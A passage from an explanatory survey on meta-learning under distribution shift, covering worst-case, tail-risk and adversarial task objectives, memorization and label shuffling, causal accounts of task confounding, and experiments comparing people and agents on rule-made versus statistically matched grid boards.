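Each choice is best for a different range of shifts. The tail objective equals the highest average error possible when no kind of task becomes more than $1/(1-\alpha)$ times as common as in training. Here that factor is 1.5, so no kind of hospital can make up more than half of the deployment. The least favourable mix is half small urban and half rural, where B has an error of 16%, A has 17% and C has 18%. If every deployment hospital is rural, C is the best choice. If the mix doesn't change at all, C's average error is six percentage points higher than A's. The developer can't infer from these figures how the learners would do at a fourth kind of hospital.

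Experiments show the same trade-off. Collins and colleagues trained models to fit sine waves from five points each, using 95 easy tasks with small amplitudes and five hard ones with large amplitudes. They tested the models on the whole range of amplitudes. Worst-case training reduced the error on the worst task from 3.89 to 2.82 but raised the average error from 1.02 to 1.09.

In a second experiment, each task was an alphabet, and the model had to tell 20 of its characters apart after one example of each:

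| Accuracy | MAML | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|
| Training alphabets, average | 99.2% | 92.2% |
| Training alphabets, worst | 33.9% | 82.4% |
| New alphabets, average | 67.6% | 74.3% |
| New alphabets, worst | 49.7% | 58.4% |

Worst-case training lost seven points on familiar alphabets and gained about as much on new ones. However, it also sampled all alphabets equally, which might have produced part of the gain without the new objective. MAML instead sampled each alphabet in proportion to the number of 20-character problems it can provide, and an alphabet with 40 characters provides 2.6 million times as many as one with 25. The sine-wave experiment is a cleaner comparison because both methods sampled tasks in the same way.

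Worst-case training has other drawbacks. A few impossible or mislabelled tasks can dominate it. It is also practical only with a fairly small number of tasks, so the researchers had to group similar problems together. *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization* (2024) adds that it needs special algorithms and tricks to keep training stable.

Tail-risk training is less extreme, but it uses computation on tasks that it then ignores. At $\alpha = 0.7$, the level the 2023 paper used for regression, the learner adapts to ten tasks for every three it learns from. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (2023) applies the tail objective to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, and samples high-risk tasks more often. *Distributionally robust minimization in meta-learning for system identification* (2025) applies the same objective to models that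 learn how a physical system behaves.

### Letting an adversary choose the tasks

Reweighting a fixed list of tasks can't produce one that isn't on the list. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation*, instead train a second network to generate difficult tasks. A few numbers specify each task, such as the amplitude and phase of a sine wave or the mass and length of a pendulum. The second network, the adversary, starts from the original distribution $p_0$ over these numbers and reshapes it into a new distribution $p_\phi$ on which the learner does worse:

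$$\min_\theta\;\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}\sim p_\phi}\big[\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{T};\theta)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\phi)\le\delta$$

The limit $\delta$ sets how large a shift the learner trains for. Without a limit, the adversary could put all its weight on a few very hard tasks. Training alternates between the two networks, so the learner improves on the current tasks and then the adversary makes them harder.

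The researchers compared this method with the other objectives, all using MAML. For sine waves with uniformly distributed amplitudes and phases, the squared errors were:

| Objective in training | Original tasks: average | Original tasks: worst half | Adversary's tasks: average | Adversary's tasks: worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.499 | 0.858 | 0.508 | 0.883 |
| Worst case | 0.539 | 0.868 | 0.548 | 0.879 |
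| Tail risk | 0.479 | 0.793 | 0.499 | 0.836 |
| Adversarial | 0.459 | 0.782 | 0.405 | 0.671 |

The adversarial learner's large advantage on the adversary's tasks is weak evidence of robustness, because the learner's own training produced that task distribution. The learner even made smaller errors on those tasks than on the original ones. Ordinary MAML did only slightly worse on the adversary's tasks than on the original ones, so the shift was mild for a learner that hadn't trained for it.

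On the original tasks, tail-risk and adversarial training each reduced both average and tail error, so improving robustness doesn't always lower accuracy on familiar tasks. Worst-case training did worse than ordinary MAML on both measures. The ranking was less clear in other settings. When the pendulums' masses and lengths followed a normal distribution, tail-risk training slightly beat adversarial training on the original tasks.

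Adversarial training still relies on future tasks differing only in the parameters that the designer chose to vary. An adversary that can change a pendulum's mass and length can't generate a pendulum with a rusty hinge. Wang and colleagues also warn that the adversary can concentrate on some difficult combinations of parameters and miss others.

### Keeping several policies in reserve

All of these robust objectives require the developer to decide in advance how large a shift to prepare for. In *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022) postpone that decision until after deployment. Their method, DiAMetR, trains several policies (rules for choosing actions), each robust to a different size of shift.

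Training starts with a policy for the original tasks. Data from these tasks also train a model that turns a short list of numbers into a task, by predicting either its rewards or how the environment responds to actions. For each size of shift $\epsilon$, an adversary searches for imagined tasks on which the policy performs badly, while keeping the KL divergence from the original distribution below $\epsilon$. The policy for that $\epsilon$ then trains on these tasks.

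After deployment, the system uses Thompson sampling, the bandit method described earlier, to choose among the policies. It runs a policy for several attempts at a task, records the reward, and gradually favours the policies that earn the most.

DiAMetR matched or beat three other methods on four simulated control problems, such as a four-legged robot searching for an unknown target, both on the original task distribution and on shifted ones. Its lead grew with the size of the shift. DiAMetR used 250 trials to choose a policy, so the other methods also got 250 trials for fine-tuning. Choosing a policy after deployment worked better than always using one trained for a medium or a large shift.

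A theoretical result helps explain the benefit of choosing later. In a simplified problem where an agent must find a hidden goal, preparing for a shift of size $\epsilon_2$ when the true size is $\epsilon_1$ can cause extra losses that grow roughly as

$$\sqrt{\max\left(\frac{\epsilon_2}{\epsilon_1},\,\frac{\epsilon_1}{\epsilon_2}\right)}$$

Suppose the policies are prepared for shifts of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Any true shift in that range is within a factor of two of a shift that one of the policies is prepared for, so this term is at most 1.4. With a single policy prepared for 0.1, the term would be 2.8 if the true shift were 0.8. But preparing for too large a shift makes the agent waste time exploring places where the goal never is.

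DiAMetR has to train all of these policies, and its trials use up real attempts at the new tasks. Running 250 trials, some with unsuitable policies, is acceptable for a simulated robot but probably not for a system that diagnoses patients. The method also assumes that the new task distribution stays the same long enough for early trials to guide choices on later tasks, and that its model can generate tasks similar to the new ones. If none of the policies suits the new tasks, the system can only find the least bad one.

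### Falling back on ordinary learning

A learner can avoid this limit by continuing to learn from the new task in a way that doesn't depend on the training tasks. Mendonca, Geng and colleagues (2020) take this approach in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling*.

The agent first learns a model that predicts the next state and the reward after each action. The model also takes as input a context vector, a short list of numbers that identifies the task. For a new task, a few steps of gradient descent adjust this vector until the predictions fit the agent's recent experience. The policy takes the same vector as an input, so the agent can then act on a familiar kind of task without further training.

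An unfamiliar task may produce a vector that the policy has never encountered. In that case, the agent keeps improving the model and then uses it to retrain the policy. For the "experience relabeling" of the title, the agent takes states recorded in the training tasks, chooses new actions for them, and uses the model to predict what would happen in the new task. The policy then trains on these artificial experiences with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Each prediction covers only one step, so errors don't build up over long sequences.

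In one test, a simulated cheetah learned to run at target speeds of up to 1.5 metres per second and then had to reach speeds between 2.5 and 3. In another, a four-legged robot learned to walk in directions covering three quarters of a circle and then had to walk in the remaining quarter. The method beat all the earlier methods tested on both problems. It also did best when the researchers reversed the controls of a joint that had always worked normally in training. Retraining the policy worked better than adjusting only the context vector, but performance still fell as the tasks moved further from the training range.

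Unlike this kind of fallback, training on a wider range of tasks only moves the boundary beyond which the learner fails. In the earlier example of estimating a mean of 2 after training on means between −1 and 1, the Bayes-optimal learner's squared error could never fall below 1. Widening the training range to between −1.5 and 1.5 lowers this floor to 0.25, but no amount of data from the new task will get the error below it. A learner that switches to the plain average of its observations has no such floor, so it keeps improving with more data whether the new mean is inside or outside the training range.

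Mendonca and colleagues call adaptation by gradient descent "consistent" because, under fairly general conditions, it keeps improving the model's fit to data from the new task, whatever the training tasks were. A network that has learned its whole method of adaptation has no such guarantee, because its response to an unfamiliar context is itself a prediction on unfamiliar input. The guarantee covers only reaching a local optimum, given enough data and training steps, and it applies more directly to the model of the environment than to the policy. The experiments used only 200 to 400 recorded steps from each new task, so their success is evidence that the method works in those settings, but it doesn't follow from the guarantee.

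A fallback needs labels or rewards from the new task and computing time after deployment. It also assumes that ordinary learning can solve the task with the available data. This version further assumes that the new task has the same possible states and actions as the training tasks, because it reuses their recorded states. Starting from trained weights can also hurt performance. In the earthquake experiments, training from scratch sometimes did better.

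The system also has to detect when its learned method has failed. Mendonca and colleagues fit their model to 80% of the new data and check it on the rest, and they train the policy on artificial experiences only if the model passes. A similar check would help at the invented chest hospital, where a learner that infers the mark's meaning from the number of marked scans would get only about one in ten marked scans right. Ten confirmed diagnoses of marked scans would usually expose the problem, even if the learner's prior were too rigid to ever change its answer. Following the majority diagnosis among marked scans would then be right about nine times in ten.

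### Choosing before the shift is known

Experiments on these methods used different tasks and kinds of shift, so their results don't give a single ranking. *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation* (Setlur, Li and Smith, 2021) provides evidence that such a ranking may not exist. It compares several meta-learners on new tasks from the training distribution and on tasks from a different one.

One of these meta-learners, prototypical networks, classifies an image by comparing it with the average example of each class. Another fits a support vector machine, a conventional classifier, to features that the outer loop has learned. When the test tasks came from the same distribution as 50 training tasks about types of shoe, prototypical networks got 77.7% right and the support vector machine got 74.1%. On mini-ImageNet, a popular benchmark whose test tasks use new classes of object, the support vector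 machine did better, with 77.7% to prototypical networks' 76.2%.

Those are different datasets, so the researchers also tested the mini-ImageNet learners on new images of the training classes. The rankings still differed between familiar and new classes. Some training choices also had opposite effects on the two kinds of classes. For example, always using the same context examples for each training class improved accuracy on new classes but reduced it on familiar ones.

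The ranking of methods also depends on the type of shift, so testing on one shift doesn't establish which method is best for another. When the shoe tasks used attributes that were absent from training, prototypical networks stayed ahead of the support vector machine. A developer who chose between them using mini-ImageNet would have chosen the wrong one for this shift.

Small differences in accuracy between methods are also unreliable, because many benchmarks test on only 20 new classes. Setlur and colleagues compared two learners on random sets of 20 classes drawn from 120. Their true accuracy over all 120 classes differed by half a percentage point, and the worse learner scored higher 15% of the time. When the sets were drawn from 552 classes, the worse of two learners with the same true difference scored higher 20% of the time. With 160 test classes instead of 20, it did not score higher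 in any of 100 comparisons.

Even choosing when to stop training is difficult, because the validation tasks that benchmarks usually set aside for this also differ from the test tasks. In one run, test accuracy began to fall after 30 rounds of training while validation accuracy held steady or kept rising. On another benchmark, where the best methods often differed by less than 1.5 percentage points, relying on the validation tasks lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.2 points.

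A developer who doesn't know how deployment tasks will differ can still run a more useful test by holding out several whole kinds of task that differ from the training tasks in different ways. Some of these can guide the choice of method and settings, and the others can test that choice. Clearly better performance on all of them is a good reason to prefer a method. If different methods do best on different kinds of task, the choice depends on the deployment shift, which can't yet be predicted.

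In that case, a developer can still measure in advance how much robustness reduces accuracy on familiar tasks, even though the benefit depends on the shift. In the three-hospital example, a developer willing to lose one percentage point on the familiar mix could choose learner B over A, but not C. The choice also depends on what feedback is available after deployment. Without labels, a system can adapt only to its inputs, so most of its robustness has to come from training. If tasks are short and mistakes do little harm, it can try several policies. If labels arrive steadily, a fallback is attractive because it loses little accuracy on familiar tasks as long as the system rarely switches by mistake.

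## When does a meta-learner ignore the data of the task in front of it?

The methods above help only if the learner uses a new task's data, and training doesn't guarantee that it will. If one function gives the right answers in every training task, the learner can do well in training with that function alone. The outer-loop objective then doesn't require it to use the task's data.

This could easily happen at the invented hospitals if a scan reveals where it was taken, as it did in the pneumonia study. A meta-learner could then recognise each training hospital, store in its weights what the scanner's mark means there, and get 90% of diagnoses right without using the context. It would have no stored meaning for the mark at a new hospital. Tests on new patients from the training hospitals would miss this problem, but tests on new hospitals would reveal it, even if those hospitals came from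 the training distribution. That makes it easier to detect than a learner's reliance on the number of marks.

### Tasks that one function can solve

Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019) formally defined this failure in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*. They call tasks mutually exclusive if no single model can solve all of them at once. For example, two tasks are mutually exclusive if pictures of dogs should be labeled 0 in one and 1 in the other. The training hospitals' tasks are not mutually exclusive if a model can tell from each scan which hospital it came from.

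The main example is pose prediction. Each task is one object, such as a sofa or an aeroplane. The input is a picture of the object lying on a table at a random angle, and the output is the object's rotation from its reference pose. This pose differs between objects and a picture of an unfamiliar object doesn't reveal it, so the learner needs the context of 15 pictures with known angles. But there are only 50 training objects, so a network can learn to recognise each one and memorise its reference pose.

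Yin and colleagues say that a model has completely memorised its training tasks when

$$I(\hat{y};\, D^{\text{context}} \mid x, \theta) = 0$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's prediction for the query $x$, and $\theta$ is the meta-learned weights. The mutual information is zero when changing the context does not change the prediction. Making little use of the context is harmless if the context adds little information, for example if a disease looks the same at every hospital, but harmful if the context contains a lot of information about the right answer.

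A meta-learner can memorise the training tasks and still optimise the training objective. When the query already identifies the task, even the Bayes-optimal learner for the training tasks doesn't need the context. In the pose experiments, the networks that memorised had lower training errors than the networks that used the context, so training error would have been a poor criterion for choosing between them.

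The test objects in this example come from the same collection as the training objects, so the failure comes from having too few training tasks, and more training objects should reduce it. More objects would not help if a rule that fits all of them fails in deployment. Suppose every training object faces the camera in its reference pose. A network could learn this rule from any number of objects and still fail for a customer who measures angles from the back. The rule would be a spurious correlation across tasks, and training would not have taught the network to use the context to correct it.

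### Making stored answers expensive

The remedy of Yin and colleagues penalises information in the weights that could replace the context. During training, each of these weights is a random draw from a normal distribution with a learned mean and variance. The outer loop minimises

$$\text{error on the queries} \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,r(\theta)\big)$$

where $q$ is the learned distribution of the weights and $r$ is a fixed normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Remembering 50 reference poses requires precise weights, which move $q$ away from $r$ and increase the penalty. The weights that process the context carry no penalty, so getting the answer from the context is cheaper. If $\beta$ is too small, the network still memorises. If it is too large, the network can't store enough to do the task at all.

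The researchers applied the penalty to MAML and to conditional neural processes (CNP), a method that condenses the context into a list of numbers and gives this list to a prediction network. These are the mean squared errors on 15 new objects, with angles on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Method | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 5.39 | 2.26 |
| CNP | 8.48 | 2.89 |

If the angles are spread evenly, always answering 5 would give an error of about 8.3, so the ordinary CNP had learned nothing useful about new objects. MAML did better, probably because it still takes gradient steps on the context, even from a poor starting point. A CNP that has learned to ignore its summary of the context has no other way to adapt.

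The penalty's advantage over MAML is partly due to a weak baseline. Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020), in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, found that the original MAML runs also used weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Removing it reduced MAML's error from 5.39 to 3.74 and cut the new penalty's measured benefit by about half.

An experiment with sine waves gives more direct evidence of how the penalty works. Yin and colleagues gave the network a code for each wave's amplitude along with the input, so it didn't need the context to find the amplitude. At test time, the code was random. The penalty reduced CNP's error from 0.91 to 0.11 in one setting, and the weights attached to the code fell close to zero because the network had stopped using the shortcut.

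The effect was even larger in a classification test on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Each training character always had the same label from 1 to 20, and the context held one example of each character in the task. MAML got 99.2% of training queries right before any adaptation, but only 7.8% right on new characters after adapting, when guessing would give 5%. With the penalty, accuracy before adaptation fell to 5.0%, as it should for a network that hasn't seen the context, and accuracy on new characters rose to 83.3%. On mini-ImageNet, with five classes per task, the penalty raised accuracy from 26.3% to 43.6%, only slightly better than the 41.1% of a nearest-neighbour baseline, which gives each query the label of the most similar context example.

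### Shuffling the labels

Most image benchmarks avoid memorization by assigning labels at random in each task. Suppose instead a network trains on two tasks with fixed labels. In one, cats are 0 and dogs are 1. In the other, buses are 0 and lorries are 1. The rule "0 for cats and buses, 1 for dogs and lorries" is correct for both tasks, so the network can label the images without using the context. But the rule doesn't determine the labels in a new task with horses and boats.

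Now suppose that a coin flip decides which class is labelled 0 in each task. Cats are then 0 in half of the cat-and-dog tasks and 1 in the other half, so any network that ignores the context is right only 50% of the time. One labelled example in the context is enough to work out both labels, because if a dog is 0, cats must be 1.

Rajendran and colleagues call such changes meta-augmentation. Ordinary data augmentation changes the input and keeps the label, for example by rotating a picture of a cat. Meta-augmentation keeps the input and changes the labels, in the same way for a task's context and its queries. They compare the random change $\epsilon$ to an encryption key that the learner has to recover from the context. If each pair of an input and a new label can have come from only one original label and one key, then

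$$H(Y'\mid X) = H(Y\mid X) + H(\epsilon)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, $X$ is the input, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are the original and new labels. In the example, a picture of a cat leaves no uncertainty about its original label but one bit about its new one, which is the result of the coin flip. Only the context can supply that bit.

For numerical answers, the method adds the same random amount to every answer in a task. In pose prediction, this means choosing a new reference pose for the object. The change reduced MAML's error from 3.74 to 2.34, close to the 2.26 that Yin and colleagues achieved with their penalty.

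### Using the context in a way that fails on new tasks

Random labels force a network to use the context, but they don't force it to learn a method that works for new tasks. In the example with shuffled labels, the network could learn to recognise cats, dogs, buses and lorries, then look up which label each has in the current task. It would need the context every time, but would still fail on classes it hadn't seen in training, such as horses and boats. Rajendran and colleagues call this learner overfitting, as opposed to memorization overfitting, in which the network ignores the context. The small transformers described earlier, which trained on few tasks, did something similar.

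To separate the two problems, the researchers trained learners in three ways. One kept both the groups of classes and their labels fixed, as in the two original tasks above. Another shuffled the labels within each group. The third also formed new groups, which turns the four classes in the example into 12 possible tasks. This table shows accuracy on new classes, with one context example per class:

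| Learner and dataset | Fixed groups, fixed labels | Fixed groups, shuffled labels | New groups, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML, Omniglot | 98.1% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| MAML, mini-ImageNet | 30.2% | 42.7% | 46.0% |
| MAML, objects in a robot's grip | 72.5% | 79.8% | 83.1% |
| Prototypical networks, mini-ImageNet | 32.5% | 32.5% | 37.2% |

Most of MAML's gain on mini-ImageNet came from shuffling the labels. Prototypical networks gained nothing from this, because they compare a query with the average example of each class and so can't attach a fixed label to a class. Their accuracy was still low with fixed groups and rose when the groups changed, so memorised labels can't be the only reason fixed groups are harmful. Mini-ImageNet's 64 training classes form only 12 complete groups of five, and learning to tell classes apart within those groups may be poor preparation for other groups.

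The random seed also affects whether a meta-learner ignores the context. With fixed groups and labels, some MAML runs on mini-ImageNet ignored it, while others that differed only in their seed used it but still failed on new classes. On Omniglot, fixed labels did almost no harm, which the researchers attribute to its larger training set. Yin and colleagues saw MAML collapse on Omniglot, but their tasks had 20 classes instead of five and they built their fixed-label tasks differently.

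Rajendran and colleagues warn that a learner can acquire a bias in how it learns, and then produce biased results even from an unbiased context. The learner that relies on the number of marks is an example, and randomly swapping labels during training could help. Suppose a developer swaps "disease" and "healthy" in all the records of half the training hospitals, chosen at random. The number of marks then no longer indicates which label goes with the mark, so a learner given only marks and labels has to use the labels. The original learner failed at the specialist chest hospital. If 10% of the unmarked scans there show disease, its records look exactly like those of a training hospital with many marks and swapped labels, so the new learner has already trained on similar tasks.

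Randomly swapping the labels fails if the scans show the disease clearly enough for the learner to detect the swap. The learner can then undo the swap and go back to relying on the number of marks. Random labels break a pattern across tasks only if the learner has no other way to recover the original labels.

They also require a context that reveals the key. Yin and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends prescriptions, where each patient is a task and the context is the patient's medical history. They point out that a developer can't assign prescriptions to symptoms at random. A developer could rename the drugs at random for each patient, but from a history that mentions three drugs, the system could learn little about the new names of hundreds of others. Image benchmarks avoid this problem because their contexts include an example of every class. A later section discusses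 a related method for transformers, which permutes the inputs instead.

### Is the shared label space a confounder?

Two papers explain failures of meta-learning in causal terms. A confounder is a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlated, even if neither affects the other. *The Role of Deconfounding in Meta-learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) argues that the set of labels all tasks share is a confounder that causes memorization.

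Their causal graph describes one step of MAML's outer loop. The old starting weights and the contexts influence the adapted models, whose predictions on the queries influence the new starting weights. The query labels influence both the old and the new starting weights, because both were trained on those labels. The researchers conclude that the labels create a spurious correlation between the old and new weights, which makes it harder for the adapted models to respond to the context.

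On this account, random labels help because the labels that shaped the old weights differ from those that shape the new ones. The penalty of Yin and colleagues helps by weakening the labels' influence on the old weights. Jiang and colleagues propose to block the path from the old weights to the adapted models instead, with a technique called front-door adjustment:

$$p(\theta\mid do(\theta'),S,Q)=\sum_{\Phi}p(\Phi\mid\theta',S)\sum_i p(\theta\mid\Phi,\theta'_i,Q)\,p(\theta'_i)$$

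Here $\theta'$ and $\theta$ are the old and new starting weights, $\Phi$ is the set of adapted models, and $S$ and $Q$ are the contexts and queries. $do(\theta')$ means setting the old weights from outside, so that the labels no longer influence them. The inner sum averages over parts $\theta'_i$ of the old weights. In practice, the method uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network while it makes predictions on the queries. It also trains the network to predict which of several clusters, or "bins", each example belongs to.

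The method reduces memorization. On Omniglot with fixed labels, a deep network trained with MAML correctly classified 98.6% of training queries before adapting, but only 8.8% of queries on new characters after adapting. With dropout and bins, the figures were 5.1% and 84.4%. A shallower network hardly memorized even with ordinary MAML, scoring 14.4% before adapting and 87.4% on new characters. Both networks were trained with fixed labels, so the risk of memorization depends on what a network can store as well as on the tasks.

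On mini-ImageNet, the method is much less effective than shuffling the labels:

| Training on mini-ImageNet, one example per class | Accuracy on new classes |
|---|---|
| MAML, fixed labels | 32.9% |
| MetaMix, fixed labels | 39.3% |
| Dropout and bins, fixed labels | 39.9% |
| MAML, shuffled labels | 48.7% |
| Dropout and bins, shuffled labels | 50.1% |

MetaMix is an earlier method that creates artificial examples by blending real ones. The margins of error are nearly two percentage points, so the new method's lead over MetaMix could be due to chance.

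These experiments don't establish the causal account. Dropout is a standard way to stop networks from relying on stored details, so it could reduce memorization whether or not the graph is right. The penalty of Yin and colleagues, which doesn't use front-door adjustment, reached a similar 83.3% on Omniglot. The graph also puts the problem in the wrong place. Training changes weights step by step, so new weights always depend on old ones, even in networks that use the context. The relation that fails on new tasks is between a class and its fixed label, and explaining why a network learns that relation doesn't require a confounder between successive sets of weights.

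### Do features from other tasks mislead the learner?

In the other causal account, training tasks can interfere with each other. Wang and colleagues, in *Hacking Task Confounder in Meta-Learning*, reported that doubling the number of tasks in each training batch (from four to eight on mini-ImageNet, for example) lowered accuracy on four datasets, both on new examples of the training tasks and on new tasks. But a larger batch also makes each training step less noisy, which can itself reduce generalisation, so the drop doesn't show that the tasks interfered with each other.

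The version published in 2024 drops this result from its main argument and relies on the transfer experiment described in the first section. There, Wang and colleagues measured how training task $i$ affects test task $j$ with the ratio

$$R_{i,j}=\frac{\text{error on } j \text{ after adapting to } i \text{ and then to } j}{\text{error on } j \text{ after adapting to } j \text{ only}}$$

A ratio above 1 means that task $i$ was harmful. The researchers used the ratios to sort training tasks into helpful and harmful ones for a given test task, then trained new models on batches that mixed the two. The harmful tasks were still harmful in these batches, which is better evidence about ordinary meta-learning than results from adapting to one task at a time.

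In the researchers' causal graph, two tasks share some features, and each also has features of its own. A task's label determines that task's own features and the shared ones, and these features determine the image. A good predictor for one task should ignore the features that belong only to the other. According to the researchers, task confounders arise because joint training adds a false path from those features to the first task's label.

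Their theorem supports this only if the labels of the two tasks are correlated, which may not hold in the experiments. Suppose one task is to tell cats from dogs by their ears, and the other is to tell indoor from outdoor pictures by their backgrounds. If most cats in the training data are indoors, the best classifier for cats also uses the background. If cats and dogs are equally likely to be indoors, it ignores the background. The proof confirms both cases. The theorem also includes the claim that with limited data a classifier will use the wrong features even in the second case. This is plausible because small samples contain chance correlations, but the proof doesn't derive it. In mini-ImageNet, tasks are random groups of classes, so there is no obvious reason for the labels of two tasks to be correlated.

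The harm also has simpler explanations. If the network adapts to another task first, it no longer starts from the weights that MAML learned, which could hurt even if no feature is misleading. The network may also have to unlearn the first task's labels, since label 1 can mean "dog" in one task and "piano" in the next.

The proposed fix, MetaCRL, represents images with separate factors and learns which few factors each task should use. To make sure these factors are causal, it looks for ones that work on both the context and the query examples. But context and query examples are normally random samples from the same task. If most cats are indoors in the context examples, most are probably indoors in the query examples too, so this check can't distinguish a causal feature from a misleading one.

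MetaCRL raised MAML's accuracy on mini-ImageNet from 33.2% to 41.6%, compared with 39.7% for dropout and bins. The 33.2% baseline is close to the 32.9% that Jiang and colleagues report for fixed labels and far below their 48.7% for shuffled labels. This suggests that the MetaCRL experiments used fixed labels, in which case MetaCRL may have helped mainly by reducing memorization.

The best evidence for a separate effect comes from 50 groups of tasks that the researchers selected for showing harm. On these groups, MetaCRL raised MAML's accuracy by 4.1 percentage points, MetaMix raised it by 0.4, and the dropout and bins method lowered it by 0.1. MetaMix and dropout and bins hardly helped here, even though testing on cases where a rival fails can make a method look good. MetaCRL therefore seems to do something they don't, though the result doesn't show whether it removes misleading features.

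The harm between tasks matters whatever its cause, because adding a training task can make a learner worse at some new tasks. To test the causal explanation, researchers could build pairs of tasks in which a known feature, such as a coloured border, determines the label in one task and is irrelevant in the other. They could then remove the border while keeping the labels, batch size and number of tasks the same. If the harm then disappeared, that would be good evidence for a task confounder.

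## Do meta-learners learn the rule behind the tasks or its statistical traces?

A learner can use each new task's context, do well on tasks it has never seen, and still not have learned what its designer intended. Designers often generate training tasks from a simple rule that they hope the learner will discover. But the rule also leaves statistical traces in the tasks, and a learner may do well by relying on those alone. In *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020) designed an experiment to distinguish learning the rule from relying on its statistical traces.

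### Boards with and without a rule

The task is a guessing game on a 7 × 7 grid that hides a pattern of red tiles on a blue background. One red tile is visible at the start, and the player clicks other tiles to reveal their colours until every red tile is showing. The aim is to uncover as few blue tiles as possible.

Each pattern grows from the first red tile and is a chain, a tree or a loop. A chain grows in a straight line, by one tile at each end. A tree branches in two directions at right angles and never forms a 2 × 2 block of red. A loop consists of linked 2 × 2 blocks. After each step, the pattern stops growing with probability one half. A player who works out that the pattern is a chain, and which way it runs, can finish it without a mistake.

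For comparison, the researchers needed boards that had the same statistics but were not made by such a rule. They first trained a small network on rule-made boards until it could predict a hidden tile from the other 48 about 99% of the time. They then used this network to make new boards by Gibbs sampling. Starting from a random board, they hid one tile and recoloured it red with the probability the network gave. They did the same for every other tile in random order, and repeated this sweep 20 times. The finished boards contain similar lines and clusters, but many follow none of the rules.

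Let $s_i$ be 1 if tile $i$ is red and −1 if it is blue. To check the match, the researchers compared $\sum_i s_i$, the number of red tiles minus the number of blue ones; $\sum_{i\sim j} s_i s_j$, the number of neighbouring pairs that match in colour minus the number that don't; and a similar count for triples, each consisting of a tile, its neighbour and its neighbour's neighbour. None of the three counts differed significantly between the two kinds of board.

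Kumar and colleagues call these zeroth-, first- and second-order statistics, where "order" reflects how many neighbouring tiles a count involves within one board. This usage is unrelated to the higher-order statistics defined in the first section, which are regularities across tasks.

The match on three counts doesn't prove that only the rule differs, because those counts can't capture everything about a board. Also, a neural network produced the control boards, so they contain only what that network had learned from the rule-made ones, which could make them easier for other networks.

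### People and agents on the same boards

The researchers trained one agent on rule-made boards and another on control boards, then tested each on new boards of the same kind. Each agent was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, trained by reinforcement learning for a million episodes. It gained a point for each red tile and lost one for each blue tile. The researchers also tested 50 people without prior practice, 25 on each kind of board.

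People did better on the rule-made boards than on the control boards, uncovering fewer blue tiles, while the agents did better on the control boards. People beat the agents on both kinds, so the agents might simply have been weaker players. To test this, the researchers gave the agent a convolutional first layer, which applies the same small filters across the grid, making patterns among neighbouring tiles easier to detect. The new agent beat people on the control boards but still lost to them on the rule-made boards, so general weakness can't explain the agents' trouble with rules.

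The way people played also suggests that they were using rules. On rule-made boards, they found red tiles at a higher rate in the second half of a game, as expected if they first identified a pattern and then completed it, while the agent's rate fell. On control boards, the agent's rate rose during a game and people's did not. Some control boards obeyed one of the rules by chance, and people did better on these than on the other control boards, but the agent did not.

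The comparison concerns only the kind of strategy that people and meta-learners used. It does not show that people learn faster, because they brought a lifetime of experience with lines and shapes.

### Why held-out tasks could not have shown this

The agents did fairly well on rule-made boards they had never seen. Because the same rules produce the training and held-out boards, a strategy based on the rules' statistical traces also passes this test, as the learner that counted marked scans would at held-out hospitals. Researchers often take such results as evidence that a meta-learner has discovered the underlying structure, but the results are consistent with either strategy. Distinguishing them requires tasks that keep the traces and drop the rule, or the reverse.

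Kumar and colleagues explain the agents' preference by a meta-inductive bias. An inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to favour one answer over others that fit its data equally well. Meta-learning is a way to learn such a bias from many tasks, but a meta-learner also has inductive biases of its own, called its meta-inductive bias, which affect the strategies and biases it tends to learn. The convolutional layer shifted this bias towards local patterns, and the agent improved even though it had fewer parameters.

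Statistical traces become spurious correlations when deployment tasks lack them. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (Rabinowitz, 2019) gives an example of a learner that picked up more than its designer might want. An LSTM trained on sums of waves with frequencies of 3, 4 and 5 quickly learned new sums of this kind but did not fit components at other frequencies at all.

### Eight more rules and a more direct test

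Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment with eight rules and 800 people. The rules produced copied shapes, symmetrical patterns, rectangles, closed outlines, trees, pyramids, crosses and zigzags. The researchers call the matched control boards "task metamers", after colours that look identical but mix different wavelengths. They scored players relative to a simple policy that clicks at random next to the red tiles found so far, to allow for differences in difficulty.

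On average, people again did better on rule-made boards, and agents did better on metamers. But agents did better on the rule-made boards for rectangles and crosses, so they seem able to learn some rules, and people did about equally well on symmetrical boards and their metamers. The metamers for pyramids and symmetrical patterns did not match all the neighbour statistics, which makes those two comparisons less reliable.

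These comparisons use a separate agent for each kind of board, so they show only which kind is easier for agents to learn. For the rules with the largest gaps between people and agents, the researchers also took agents trained on rule-made boards and tested them on the metamers. An agent that had learned the rule should do worse on the metamers than on new rule-made boards, but for some of the rules, the agents did at least as well. This is stronger evidence that those agents relied on statistical traces, although the researchers chose rules for which this was most likely.

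They also tried transformers and two architectures that other researchers had linked to learning abstractions. One adds an external memory to the recurrent network, and the other compares every pair of tiles for similarity. Changing the architecture can change what a meta-learner acquires, but after eight million episodes of training, all three still did better on metamers on average.

### Teaching rules through descriptions and programs

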